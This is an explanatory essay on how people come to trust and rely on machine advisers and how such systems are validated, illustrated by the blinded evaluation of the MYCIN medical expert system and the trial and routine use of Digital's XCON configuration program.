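# Trust in Expert-System Advice and the Validation It Needs

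## What it means to trust, rely on and validate a machine adviser

A machine adviser is any program that recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may then accept or reject. Examples include programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors, cockpit systems that direct pilots to climb, and chatbots that answer questions about a rash. The person can seldom check the advice in full before acting on it, so they have to decide how far to trust it. How well that goes depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on how well the person can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have terms for the different parts of this process, but they don't all use them in the same way.

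### Kinds of machine adviser

An expert system is a machine adviser built from the knowledge of human specialists. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, cite an older definition of it as "a computer model of expert human reasoning". They use the term for programs of several designs, but the typical one consists of if–then rules. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical screening tool for dengue fever. A rule-based version might contain a few hundred rules, such as "if the patient has had a high fever for two days, and has been where dengue is common, and has a low platelet count, then suspect dengue". The program chains such rules until it reaches a conclusion, and a doctor who doubts the conclusion can read back through the rules that led to it.

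A statistical model starts from past cases instead. Its developers collect thousands of patients' records, including each patient's eventual diagnosis, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best connect the findings with the diagnosis. No specialist has to explain why a finding has the weight it does. For a new patient, the model returns a number, such as a 70% probability of dengue.

A conversational AI is a chatbot built on a large language model. Its developers did not limit it to dengue or to medicine. A patient describes the illness in their own words and gets back several paragraphs, which may contain a diagnosis, some reasons, a warning and a suggestion to see a doctor. Research on reliance has mostly involved simpler advisers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted decisions have typically used models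 that predict a single label.

That difference makes testing harder. O'Keefe and O'Leary pointed out that anyone can compare a model's number with what was later observed, but comparing an expert system's page of tax advice with another tax plan takes considerable expertise, and even then the size of the difference may be unclear. The problem is worse with chatbots, because one reply can contain a right diagnosis and a wrong dose, and the reader may act on either.

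### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, following the advice. They borrow the distinction from a psychological framework by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A nurse may trust a program but have no time to open it, or may find that entering the data takes more effort than the answer is worth. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire about trust and a count of how often people follow the advice therefore can't substitute for each other.

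*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude because workload and self-confidence also affect what people intend and do, and a definition that includes behaviour mixes those influences up with trust. That seems a good reason for anyone trying to explain why people follow advice.

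Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when a doctor sends a dengue patient home because the program returned "not dengue". Under-reliance means rejecting right advice; *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate diagnosis from an AI system. Both terms describe outcomes, which several tendencies can produce. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more. A person can over-rely in one case without showing any bias, because following advice that turns out wrong may still have been the best choice at the time.

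### When trust fits the adviser

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches what a system can do. Calibration is the overall match. If a program that advises on dengue is right about eight times in ten, a doctor who expects that accuracy has calibrated trust. If she expects more, she overtrusts the program, and if she expects less, she distrusts it. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If someone trusts a program that is right 60% of the time nearly as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If the dengue program does well with adults and badly with infants, a doctor whose trust has high functional specificity is more cautious about its advice on infants. A doctor whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes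 more cautious on a morning when the laboratory's platelet counter is out of order.

Lee and See sort the information that trust in a system can rest on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. A doctor might know, for example, that the program was right about 47 of the last 50 patients. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. The doctor might have read the rules and found them sensible. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The doctor might know that a health ministry commissioned it for clinics like hers.

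The three kinds of adviser differ in the information they offer about their performance, process and purpose. Rules show the process directly. The user of a statistical model with thousands of weights has to rely mostly on its performance. A chatbot will explain its answer on request, but the explanation is also generated text and need not describe the computation that produced the answer. A chatbot's purpose is so general that it gives a doctor little reason for or against using it on dengue.

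People also infer from a run of good answers that the mechanism is sound, and from this that the designers meant well. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and sturdy when it has several. They add that supplying the right information is not enough, because people decide whether to trust by reasoning about evidence, by relying on category and reputation ("hospital software is reliable"), and by responding with feeling. On their account, feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling.

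Much of this account comes from research on trust between people, and Lee and See are careful about how far they apply it to machines. A machine has no intentions, so "purpose" can only refer to those of its designers. Trust between colleagues is also mutual, since each is aware of how the other sees them and may act to deserve trust. This does not happen between an operator and a controller. People may still ascribe motives to automation as it takes on human features such as speech, so there is reason to expect confused judgements of purpose when the adviser converses.

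### Verification, validation and the reference standard

Calibrated trust matches the adviser's quality, so someone has to establish that quality. Verification means checking that developers built a system as specified, which O'Keefe and O'Leary call "building the system right". Verifying the dengue program would, for example, catch a chain of rules that leads back to its own starting point. Validation, or "building the right system", means checking that a system performs well enough for its intended use, for instance by comparing the program's conclusions with laboratory results for patients like those it will serve.

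A program can pass verification and still fail validation. O'Keefe and O'Leary attribute this to an expert system being both software and a model of human knowledge, so code without errors can carry out a mistaken rule. They also insist on the words "intended use", because a model may be valid for one application and not for another. This is why testers value external validation, which uses cases from places or periods that played no part in building the system. Test cases and routine use can both be evidence of validity, but they show different things.

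Validation needs a reference standard, which is the answer treated as correct when scoring the advice. For dengue, this could be a blood test that detects the virus. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, also accept expert consensus as the correct answer, and for many kinds of advice there is nothing better. But scoring against a panel of specialists measures agreement with the panel, so an adviser loses points when it is right and the panel is wrong.

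O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish validity from credibility, the extent to which users find a system believable. A valid system may fail to convince anyone. They also warn that a well-designed interface can make a system more credible than it should be, which is a failure of calibration in Lee and See's terms.

### A hundred cases

In a small example, a doctor judges 100 patients, writing down "dengue" or "not dengue" for each before seeing the adviser's answer. Judged against the blood test, the doctor's answer is right in 70 cases, the adviser's is right in 80, and both are right in 60. That leaves 20 cases where only the adviser is right, 10 where only the doctor is right, and 10 where both are wrong.

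| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctor gets 80 final answers right if she always follows the adviser and 70 if she never does. If she knows in each case which answer to believe, she gets 90 right: the 60 that both get right, the 20 that only the adviser gets right and the 10 that only she does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. The highest accuracy the two can reach together is the adviser's accuracy plus the share of cases that only the human gets right, here 80 + 10. The gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the shares that only one of them gets right, here 10, because the better one's accuracy already includes the larger share.

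The doctor's choice matters only in the 30 cases where the answers differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the proportion of disagreements in which a person follows the adviser. A doctor who always chooses correctly follows it in 20 of the 30. Suppose another doctor also follows it in 20, but picks them at random. On average she gets two-thirds of the 20 cases where the adviser is right and one-third of the 10 where she is right, about 17 in all, which brings her total to about 77. She relies on the adviser as often as she should, but she would have done better by always following it. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the adviser in the wrong cases a discrimination loss, and separate it from the loss that comes from following too often or too seldom.

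Two ratios describe what she does in the disagreements. Let *a* be the share of the 20 cases in which she switches to the right advice, and *s* the share of the 10 in which she keeps her own right answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets these out, after Schemmer and colleagues, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Her score is then

right answers = 60 + 20*a* + 10*s*.

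She does better than blind following only if 20*a* + 10*s* exceeds 20, which means she must be right more than half the time when she overrules the adviser. She is right in only a third of the disagreements, so she needs some further cue to tell which ones those are.

The formula also shows a problem with the usual definitions. Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0. She rejects 2 pieces of right advice, gives up all 10 of her own right answers, and scores 78. That is below the adviser's 80, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But 10 of her mistakes came from following the adviser and only 2 from rejecting its advice, which suggests that she relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues object to the standard definition partly because it leads to contradictions like this one. Always following the adviser would gain her 2 cases, while following it more selectively would gain her up to 12,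 so telling her to "trust it more" would be correct but nearly useless.

The two accuracies also don't determine how much there is to gain. If the doctor is still right in 70 of 100 cases and the adviser in 80, but both are right in 70, she is never right where the adviser is wrong. The most they can get right between them then falls to 80, and she loses a case every time she overrules the adviser in a disagreement. If both are right in only 50, the maximum is 100. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain, and that much depends on whether the person and the model err on the same cases.

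Testing the doctor without measuring the adviser's accuracy is also inadequate. If a habit of following the program raised her accuracy from 70 to 80 cases out of 100, the same habit lowers it to 60 at a clinic where the program is right in only 60.

The example depends on the doctor writing down her own answer first. Without that, researchers can only count how often people agree with wrong advice, as in an older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe. By that count, even the doctor who always chooses correctly counts as over-relying in 10 of the 20 cases where the adviser errs, because she had made the same mistake on her own. The ceiling of 90 also holds only if she picks one of two finished answers. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that an exchange of information can lead to an answer neither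 side began with. With a chatbot, that could correct some of the ten cases where both were wrong.

Ferrario and colleagues also stress that such scores are available only after the fact. At the bedside, the doctor has the patient, her own opinion and the adviser's answer. The blood result that would settle the question isn't back yet, and the figure of 90 doesn't help her decide which answer to believe. For the next patient, she can use the adviser's track record on past cases, if somebody has kept one in enough detail to show where the adviser failed.

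## MYCIN: a medical adviser judged blind against specialists

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system, in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It first covered bacteraemia, the presence of bacteria in the blood, and later meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to choose drugs for these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism, because a patient can die while the culture is still growing. Nobody can check the advice at that moment, and the team came to doubt that the later laboratory result was the right standard anyway. They evaluated the program three times, and only the third evaluation gave them a figure they could interpret.

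### From rules to a prescription

MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if–then rules. For example, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain dye), is round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the findings supported the conclusion. The streptococcus rule had a factor of 0.7. When several rules applied to the same organism, the program combined their certainty factors into one figure.

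The program worked backwards from its goal. Choosing a treatment required a list of likely organisms. To decide whether streptococcus belonged on the list, the program tried to establish the conditions of the rules that concluded "streptococcus", either from other rules or by asking the doctor. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of the team's own book about the project, explains this choice. Because the program controlled the dialogue, a doctor only had to type a word or two at a time, and the team did not have to make a computer understand ordinary English. But a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it.

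After asking its questions, MYCIN had a list of organisms with an estimate of how likely each was. It selected drugs to cover all the likely ones, checked them against the patient's allergies, age and other conditions, and calculated doses from weight and kidney function. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, two team members varied the certainty factors over a wide range and the program's decisions hardly changed. The content of the rules mattered more than the exact certainty factors, so testing MYCIN largely meant testing whether the team had collected the right rules and enough of them.

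### An approval rate of 75%

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred bacteraemia cases through the program, revising the rules whenever they found a problem. The advice impressed them, but they thought anecdotes were a poor basis for reporting success. Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his dissertation on MYCIN, therefore designed a formal test. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through the program himself and then read printouts of the questions and advice for the other 14. They approved just under 75% of the advice.

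For a second bacteraemia study, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford. It paid the evaluators a small fee and gave them the patients' charts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The team had improved the rules considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

MYCIN's developers had wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used it on patients, so 75% looked disappointing. But they couldn't judge the result properly because they had never measured how often the same judges would approve a human specialist's advice. A score of 75% would be poor if specialists scored 95% with such a panel, but excellent if they scored 60%.

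The evaluators in both studies also knew they were judging a computer, and the team suspected that this made some of them stricter. One evaluator, who had seen only the patient's chart, commented that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and that one would have to see such a patient to judge.

### Ten cases, ten prescribers, eight evaluators

In the third evaluation, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the team had people prescribe for the same patients as MYCIN and concealed where the advice came from. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules on meningitis picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. All ten were difficult to diagnose. They had to include at least one case each of viral, tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral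 cases. A written summary gave each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to the start of treatment. MYCIN received only the information in these summaries, and the team did not change the program.

The same summaries went to eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. This gave ten prescriptions for each patient: one from each of the eight, one from MYCIN, and the treatment the county hospital's doctors had actually given.

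Eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. They received them in random order and a uniform format, without knowing who the prescribers were or that one was a program. For each of the ten patients, the team asked each evaluator to write down his own treatment before rating the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber. The table counts the first two categories as "acceptable".

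| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| County hospital's doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
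| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the county hospital's doctors on the number of cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment. A single vote could change that number. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN recommended penicillin, which four evaluators had also chosen. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected the advice, so the vote was tied and the case did not count in MYCIN's favor.

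Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), so the evaluators probably did not rate all ten equally, as the student's 30% already suggests. Yu and colleagues claimed only that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists, and the test does not establish that it was better than the best of them. The test's degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, imply that it used 80 scores, one for each prescriber from each evaluator. If so, it accounts for chance in the choice of evaluators but not in the choice of patients, which could matter a good deal with only ten patients. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation and add that they had tested the program on several hundred others, though without blinding.

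The ranking of the human prescribers seems more informative than MYCIN's narrow lead. The evaluators, who didn't know whose prescriptions they were rating, put the student last and the resident near the bottom. The ratings therefore reflect training to some extent, although one faculty specialist scored below the resident. MYCIN scored alongside the specialists.

MYCIN also seems to have received lower ratings because it prescribed sparingly. In all three cases where it failed to win a majority, it recommended penicillin alone, while at least half of the evaluators had chosen two drugs. The county hospital's doctors, by contrast, gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

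### How often the judges agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the 800 ratings, and the team published his results in *The Problem of Evaluation*. He first looked for contradictions and found 15 ratings in which an evaluator had rejected a treatment identical to his own, and 22 in which an evaluator had given different marks to identical treatments. This probably happened because the forms also listed doses, which some evaluators considered although the team had asked them to judge only the choice of drug. These 37 ratings are under 5% of the total, but they average nearly four per prescriber, more than the two-rating gap between MYCIN and the best specialist.

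The evaluators disagreed with one another far more than they contradicted themselves. Letsinger counted how many of the eight evaluators had found each of the 100 prescriptions acceptable. For 53 prescriptions, the count was between three and five, so there was no two-thirds majority either way. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time.

The evaluators agreed with each other in 59.1% of cases, only slightly more often than chance would predict. They accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5%. Two people accepting at random at that rate would agree in 0.535² + 0.465² of cases, or about 50.2%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluators scored (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.18.

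Letsinger looked for a cause of the evaluators' disagreement that the team could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so a few odd ones had not produced most of it. Pairs of evaluators with similar leniency agreed no more often than other pairs, so differences in leniency did not explain it either. He found slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too weak to explain much. As far as he could tell, the evaluators were qualified people who often differed about how to treat difficult patients.

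Disagreement on this scale limits the score any adviser can get. To estimate that limit, Letsinger found the cases where an evaluator's own treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions and looked up how the other seven evaluators had rated it. The evaluators averaged about 70%, so an adviser as good as the panel would score about the same, and probably no adviser could have reached the 90% the team had wanted. Half of the evaluators scored higher than every prescriber, including MYCIN, but they may have had an advantage because they could have read the ten prescriptions before choosing their own treatments.

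Disagreement among evaluators also pushes scores together. If evaluators agreed no more often than chance would predict, good and bad prescribers alike would score around 40 out of 80. Disagreement therefore makes it easier for a program to look about as good as the specialists, which is what the team hoped to show. Including a student protects the MYCIN study from this objection, because the student's low score shows that the panel could detect at least a large difference in skill.

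A split panel can't show whether an answer is a mistake or a minority opinion. When four specialists choose penicillin alone and four reject it, either half could be right. Asking eighty specialists would give a better estimate of how many favour penicillin alone, but it wouldn't settle whether that is the right treatment.

The team also concluded that MYCIN's 75% score in the earlier studies was better than Stanford's specialists could generally achieve. The evidence for this is weaker, because the score came from bacteraemia cases rated by judges who knew they were rating a computer, and the team never had a person prescribe for those cases.

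### Why the team did not score by the patient's recovery

The team counted MYCIN's advice as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both later proved mistaken. They considered judging the advice by whether the patient got better, or by whether the treatment suited the organism that the laboratory eventually found, but rejected both as the main standard. Patients can die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong one. It is also hard to call MYCIN's advice wrong if it covers the four most likely bacteria and the culture then grows a fifth that no specialist expected.

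If prescribers had been scored on whether they missed the organism, as in the last column of the table, five would have tied for first place with no misses, including the specialist whom the evaluators rated lowest. This scoring would also have rewarded heavy prescribing, because anyone who gives three broad-spectrum drugs to every patient will seldom miss an organism.

The team's argument holds for a single patient, but less well for large groups. In a trial comparing several hundred patients whose doctors used MYCIN with several hundred whose doctors did not, deaths despite good treatment and recoveries despite poor treatment would roughly even out, so a difference in survival would be evidence of the program's effect. But such a trial would require doctors to use MYCIN on real patients, and the program never reached that stage.

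### Four steps out of nine

The team divided the development of an expert system into nine steps. MYCIN completed the first four.

| Step | MYCIN |
|---|---|
| 1. Design, with long-range goals | Completed |
| 2. Prototype that shows the idea is feasible | Completed |
| 3. Refinement on informal test cases | Completed |
| 4. Structured evaluation of performance | Completed, in three studies |
| 5. Structured evaluation of acceptability to users | Not done |
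| 6. Extended service in a prototype setting | Not done |
| 7. Follow-up studies of large-scale usefulness | Not done |
| 8. Changes to allow wide distribution | Not done |
| 9. General release, with plans for maintenance | Not done |

Following the steps in order helps to identify why a program failed. If it did well at step 4 but users reject it at step 5, the quality of its advice is probably not the reason. The team reported that few expert systems had reached step 4 and essentially none had gone through a formal step 5.

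MYCIN never entered routine use, which *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes mainly to practical obstacles. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a string of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN's team lacked the resources to connect it to those computers. MYCIN also ran on a shared research machine, and when that was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

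Other reasons had to do with the team. Two members with expertise in infectious diseases were leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for more kinds of infection. Money for that work was hard to get, and the researchers had become more interested in building a new system than in installing this one. Active work stopped in late 1978, before the article reporting MYCIN's success against the specialists appeared. The researchers do not give legal liability as a reason, although Yu and colleagues had listed legal implications as an open question.

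The team write that they could have tested MYCIN in a clinic with little extra effort but didn't, mainly because they expected doctors to reject it. No one tested that prediction. MYCIN therefore provides evidence about the quality of a program's advice, but almost none about whether working doctors would have trusted it or relied on it in the right cases.

The evaluation also went out of date. The 65% result describes the program as it stood in the late 1970s. Within five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins had changed the treatment of several common infections, and nobody had updated the program's rules.

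The team designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around the obstacles it had seen with MYCIN. ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. It replaced a form that they filled in by hand, took five to seven minutes to use, and later printed the progress note that they would otherwise have dictated.

### What doctors wanted from a computer

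The team had long believed that doctors would accept a program's advice only if the program could explain it. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the team's 1980 survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

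Explaining its decisions to the doctor ranked first (1.42), and being available at any time and place ranked second (1.14). Never making an error in treatment (−0.25) and never making a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) ranked near the bottom, and becoming the standard for acceptable practice ranked last (−0.80).

The survey doesn't quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that doctors would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The physicians said that a program need not be perfect, but no item asked whether it should be as accurate as a specialist. Most of them had also never used the systems they were rating. They gave a rating of only 0.35 to the requirement that a program take little effort to learn or use, while the MYCIN team expected effort to be a main reason for doctors to reject their program. MYCIN already had the feature that the physicians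 rated highest, and the team still did not think doctors would use the program.

The sample was also local and partly self-selected, and only 41% of the doctors outside the course replied. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledged that they could not be certain their findings applied to the whole country, though they saw no reason to expect a very different result.

### Whether an explanation is evidence

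A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule behind a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could do this. Other developers adopted the idea. By 1996, according to *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, people assumed that every expert system needed explanations, though they had no theory of why users would benefit.

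Ye and Johnson (1995) tested the belief in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion, a justification explains why those steps are sound, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan. For the streptococcus rule, a trace would cite the dye, the shape and the chains, while a justification might add that streptococci grow in chains because they divide in one direction and stay attached. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications had the largest effect, whereas MYCIN's HOW and WHY answers were mostly traces.

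The experiment was small, and it measured whether the auditors' beliefs changed, not whether they became better at telling right advice from wrong. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply to other fields where no one can readily verify a decision, but in those fields it is especially hard to know whether more acceptance is a good thing.

A convincing explanation is stronger evidence that advice is right when wrong advice seldom comes with one. Suppose a program is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor finds the explanation convincing in 72 of those 80. If she is also convinced in 16 of the 20 cases where the program is wrong, then the advice is right in 72 of the 88 cases where she is convinced, or 82%. That is barely above the 80% she could have expected without reading any explanation. If she is convinced in only 6 of the 20 wrong cases, the figure rises to 72 of 78, or 92%.

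MYCIN's traces would have helped doctors catch some errors more than others. A doctor who had typed in the wrong stain result could notice it in the trace, and a specialist might also spot a bad rule. But Yu and colleagues thought the program would be most valuable to doctors with limited experience of a given infection, who are the least likely to recognise a bad rule. A trace also could not show that the team had forgotten to write a rule. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive". Persuasiveness is a doubtful aim for a program that is sometimes wrong, because it also makes the wrong advice more convincing.

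Later experiments with newer kinds of AI suggest this risk is real. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report from iStart, describes a study in which people screened ideas with an AI's recommendations. Those who also received written explanations followed the recommendations more often, especially when the AI recommended rejection, and so rejected more ideas that an expert panel thought should have advanced.

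Explanations can also reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes maze experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple, but made no difference when both were hard or both were easy. The simple explanation was a path highlighted on the maze, which anyone can follow to see whether it reaches the exit. A doctor could similarly follow the reasoning in MYCIN's trace to "streptococcus", but would still have to wait for the culture to find out whether the patient had it.

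## XCON at Digital: what routine use and test cases can prove

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, had an expert system in regular use nine months after its first demonstration, whereas MYCIN never reached a working clinic. The program checked customers' orders and worked out how the parts fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it as R1, and Digital renamed it XCON. Its mistakes did less harm than a doctor's and came to light sooner, because a technician was about to build the machine. Digital ran a formal trial and then counted the problems staff reported in use, so the trial's result can be compared with those reports.

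### From an order to a set of diagrams

McDermott explains in *The Formative Years* (1981) that Digital let customers choose their own components instead of selling a few standard systems, so most of its systems were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others lacked a part that another required. Employees called technical editors worked out a configuration for each order and gave diagrams of it to the technicians who assembled the system. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit describes this step as a bottleneck that Digital had repeatedly failed to automate.

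XCON read an order, added whatever was missing, and produced the diagrams. At first it covered only one computer, the VAX-11/780. It had a set of if–then rules and a database describing each component. One rule, slightly simplified, applied when the program was fitting modules into a backplane, the board whose slots hold them. If the next module connected terminals and had no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane had enough free slots, the program would check the panel space. On each cycle the program compared all its rules with the configuration so far and applied one whose conditions held. If several held, it generally preferred the most specific. A typical order took about 1,000 cycles.

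Unlike MYCIN, which worked backwards from a goal, XCON worked forwards from the order. It built a single acceptable configuration, as McDermott (1980) describes in *R1*, instead of trying several and discarding the bad ones. McDermott had expected to need rules to check each partial configuration and reject faulty ones, but they proved unnecessary because, with enough knowledge at each step, XCON never had to undo a placement. Without those rules, however, the program had no step at which it could catch its own mistakes. If a rule for a special case was missing, XCON carried on with whatever rules applied, and a person had to notice any resulting error.

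### The trial with 50 orders

The prototype that McDermott demonstrated in April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had half the knowledge it needed. He committed to delivering a program by the end of September that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and was easy to correct on the rest. Over the summer he showed its output to configuration experts, and each problem they found led to several new rules. By September the program had about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

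Digital ran its acceptance trial in October and November. XCON configured the 50 most recent orders, and six experts examined the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second, and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which were in details finer than the technical editors normally worked out. The experts were very impressed, and Digital decided to use the program regularly in at least one plant.

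If no order contained more than one mistake, XCON configured 38 of the 50 orders correctly, or 76%, just above the promised 75%. The experts thought it would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses. Nobody tested this by having technical editors configure the same 50 orders, although the MYCIN team had made a similar comparison with its ten patients.

The program also kept changing during the trial. After each batch, McDermott corrected the rules and an engineer corrected the database, and the faulty orders went through again with the next ten. So the 12 mistakes came from several versions of XCON. If the last batch led to any corrections, the resulting version went to the plant without being tried on any new orders.

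### Relying on a program that still erred

Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980. The former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before passing them to the technicians. This check made it reasonable for Digital to rely on XCON before most of its staff trusted it.

A few months later, a new maintenance group introduced a form for reporting problems. From May to December, staff filled one in for about 40% of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected after the trial that XCON would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

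An engineer who investigated the reports found that the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as typed in, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. The first three are faults in XCON or its database. If each report concerned one problem, such faults affected about three-fifths of 40%, or 24% of orders (12 in 50).

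The exact match is partly luck, because the orders had become more complex since the trial and the forms could record only mistakes that somebody noticed. But the trial had given little reason to expect 90%. Even if the program had stayed the same, 12 faulty orders in 50 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 38% for the error rate. Correcting the 12 mistakes would bring the rate below that range only if the corrections also removed many mistakes that the 50 orders had not exposed. McDermott similarly concluded that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

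The last class of report shows under-reliance on a small scale. In about 8% of orders, staff questioned a configuration that was right.

About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and one of the main reasons for building XCON was to add the missing parts. In July 1980, a plant manager complained that these additions made the output useless for those orders, because the plant assembled what it could from the parts ordered while somebody asked the customer about the rest. McDermott and two colleagues changed the program to configure incomplete orders a second time, without the additions. XCON had followed its specification, so this was a failure of validation. The six experts in the trial were checking diagrams for technical errors and had no reason to notice it.

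According to McDermott, scepticism at Digital gave way to caution, and confidence became widespread only in the first half of 1981. By then, he feared, supporters had come to expect too much. They thought of XCON as a program that could be finished and rid of bugs, but it was more like a human expert, who still makes occasional mistakes. He doubted that a large corporation would be emotionally prepared to give much responsibility to a program it knew was fallible.

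Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer system. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching summary, credits it with 80,000 orders by 1986, an accuracy of 95–98%, and estimated savings of $25 million a year. If 95–98% is the share of orders that were wholly correct, and if that rate held throughout, then between 1,600 and 4,000 of the 80,000 orders contained errors. Accuracy was certainly lower in the early months. O'Keefe and O'Leary call such percentages meaningless on their own, because they depend on which cases the system received. That is too harsh for a figure from routine use, where the cases are the ones that matter to the company, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who expects the same figure for a new model of computer.

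### Upkeep, and the companion for sales staff

Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON needed new rules for new products and for new combinations of old ones. Digital's maintenance group was to have 12 people in its first year: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and extend the program, and three to fit it into the company's work. The programmers took about three months to learn XCON's rule language. The group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over.

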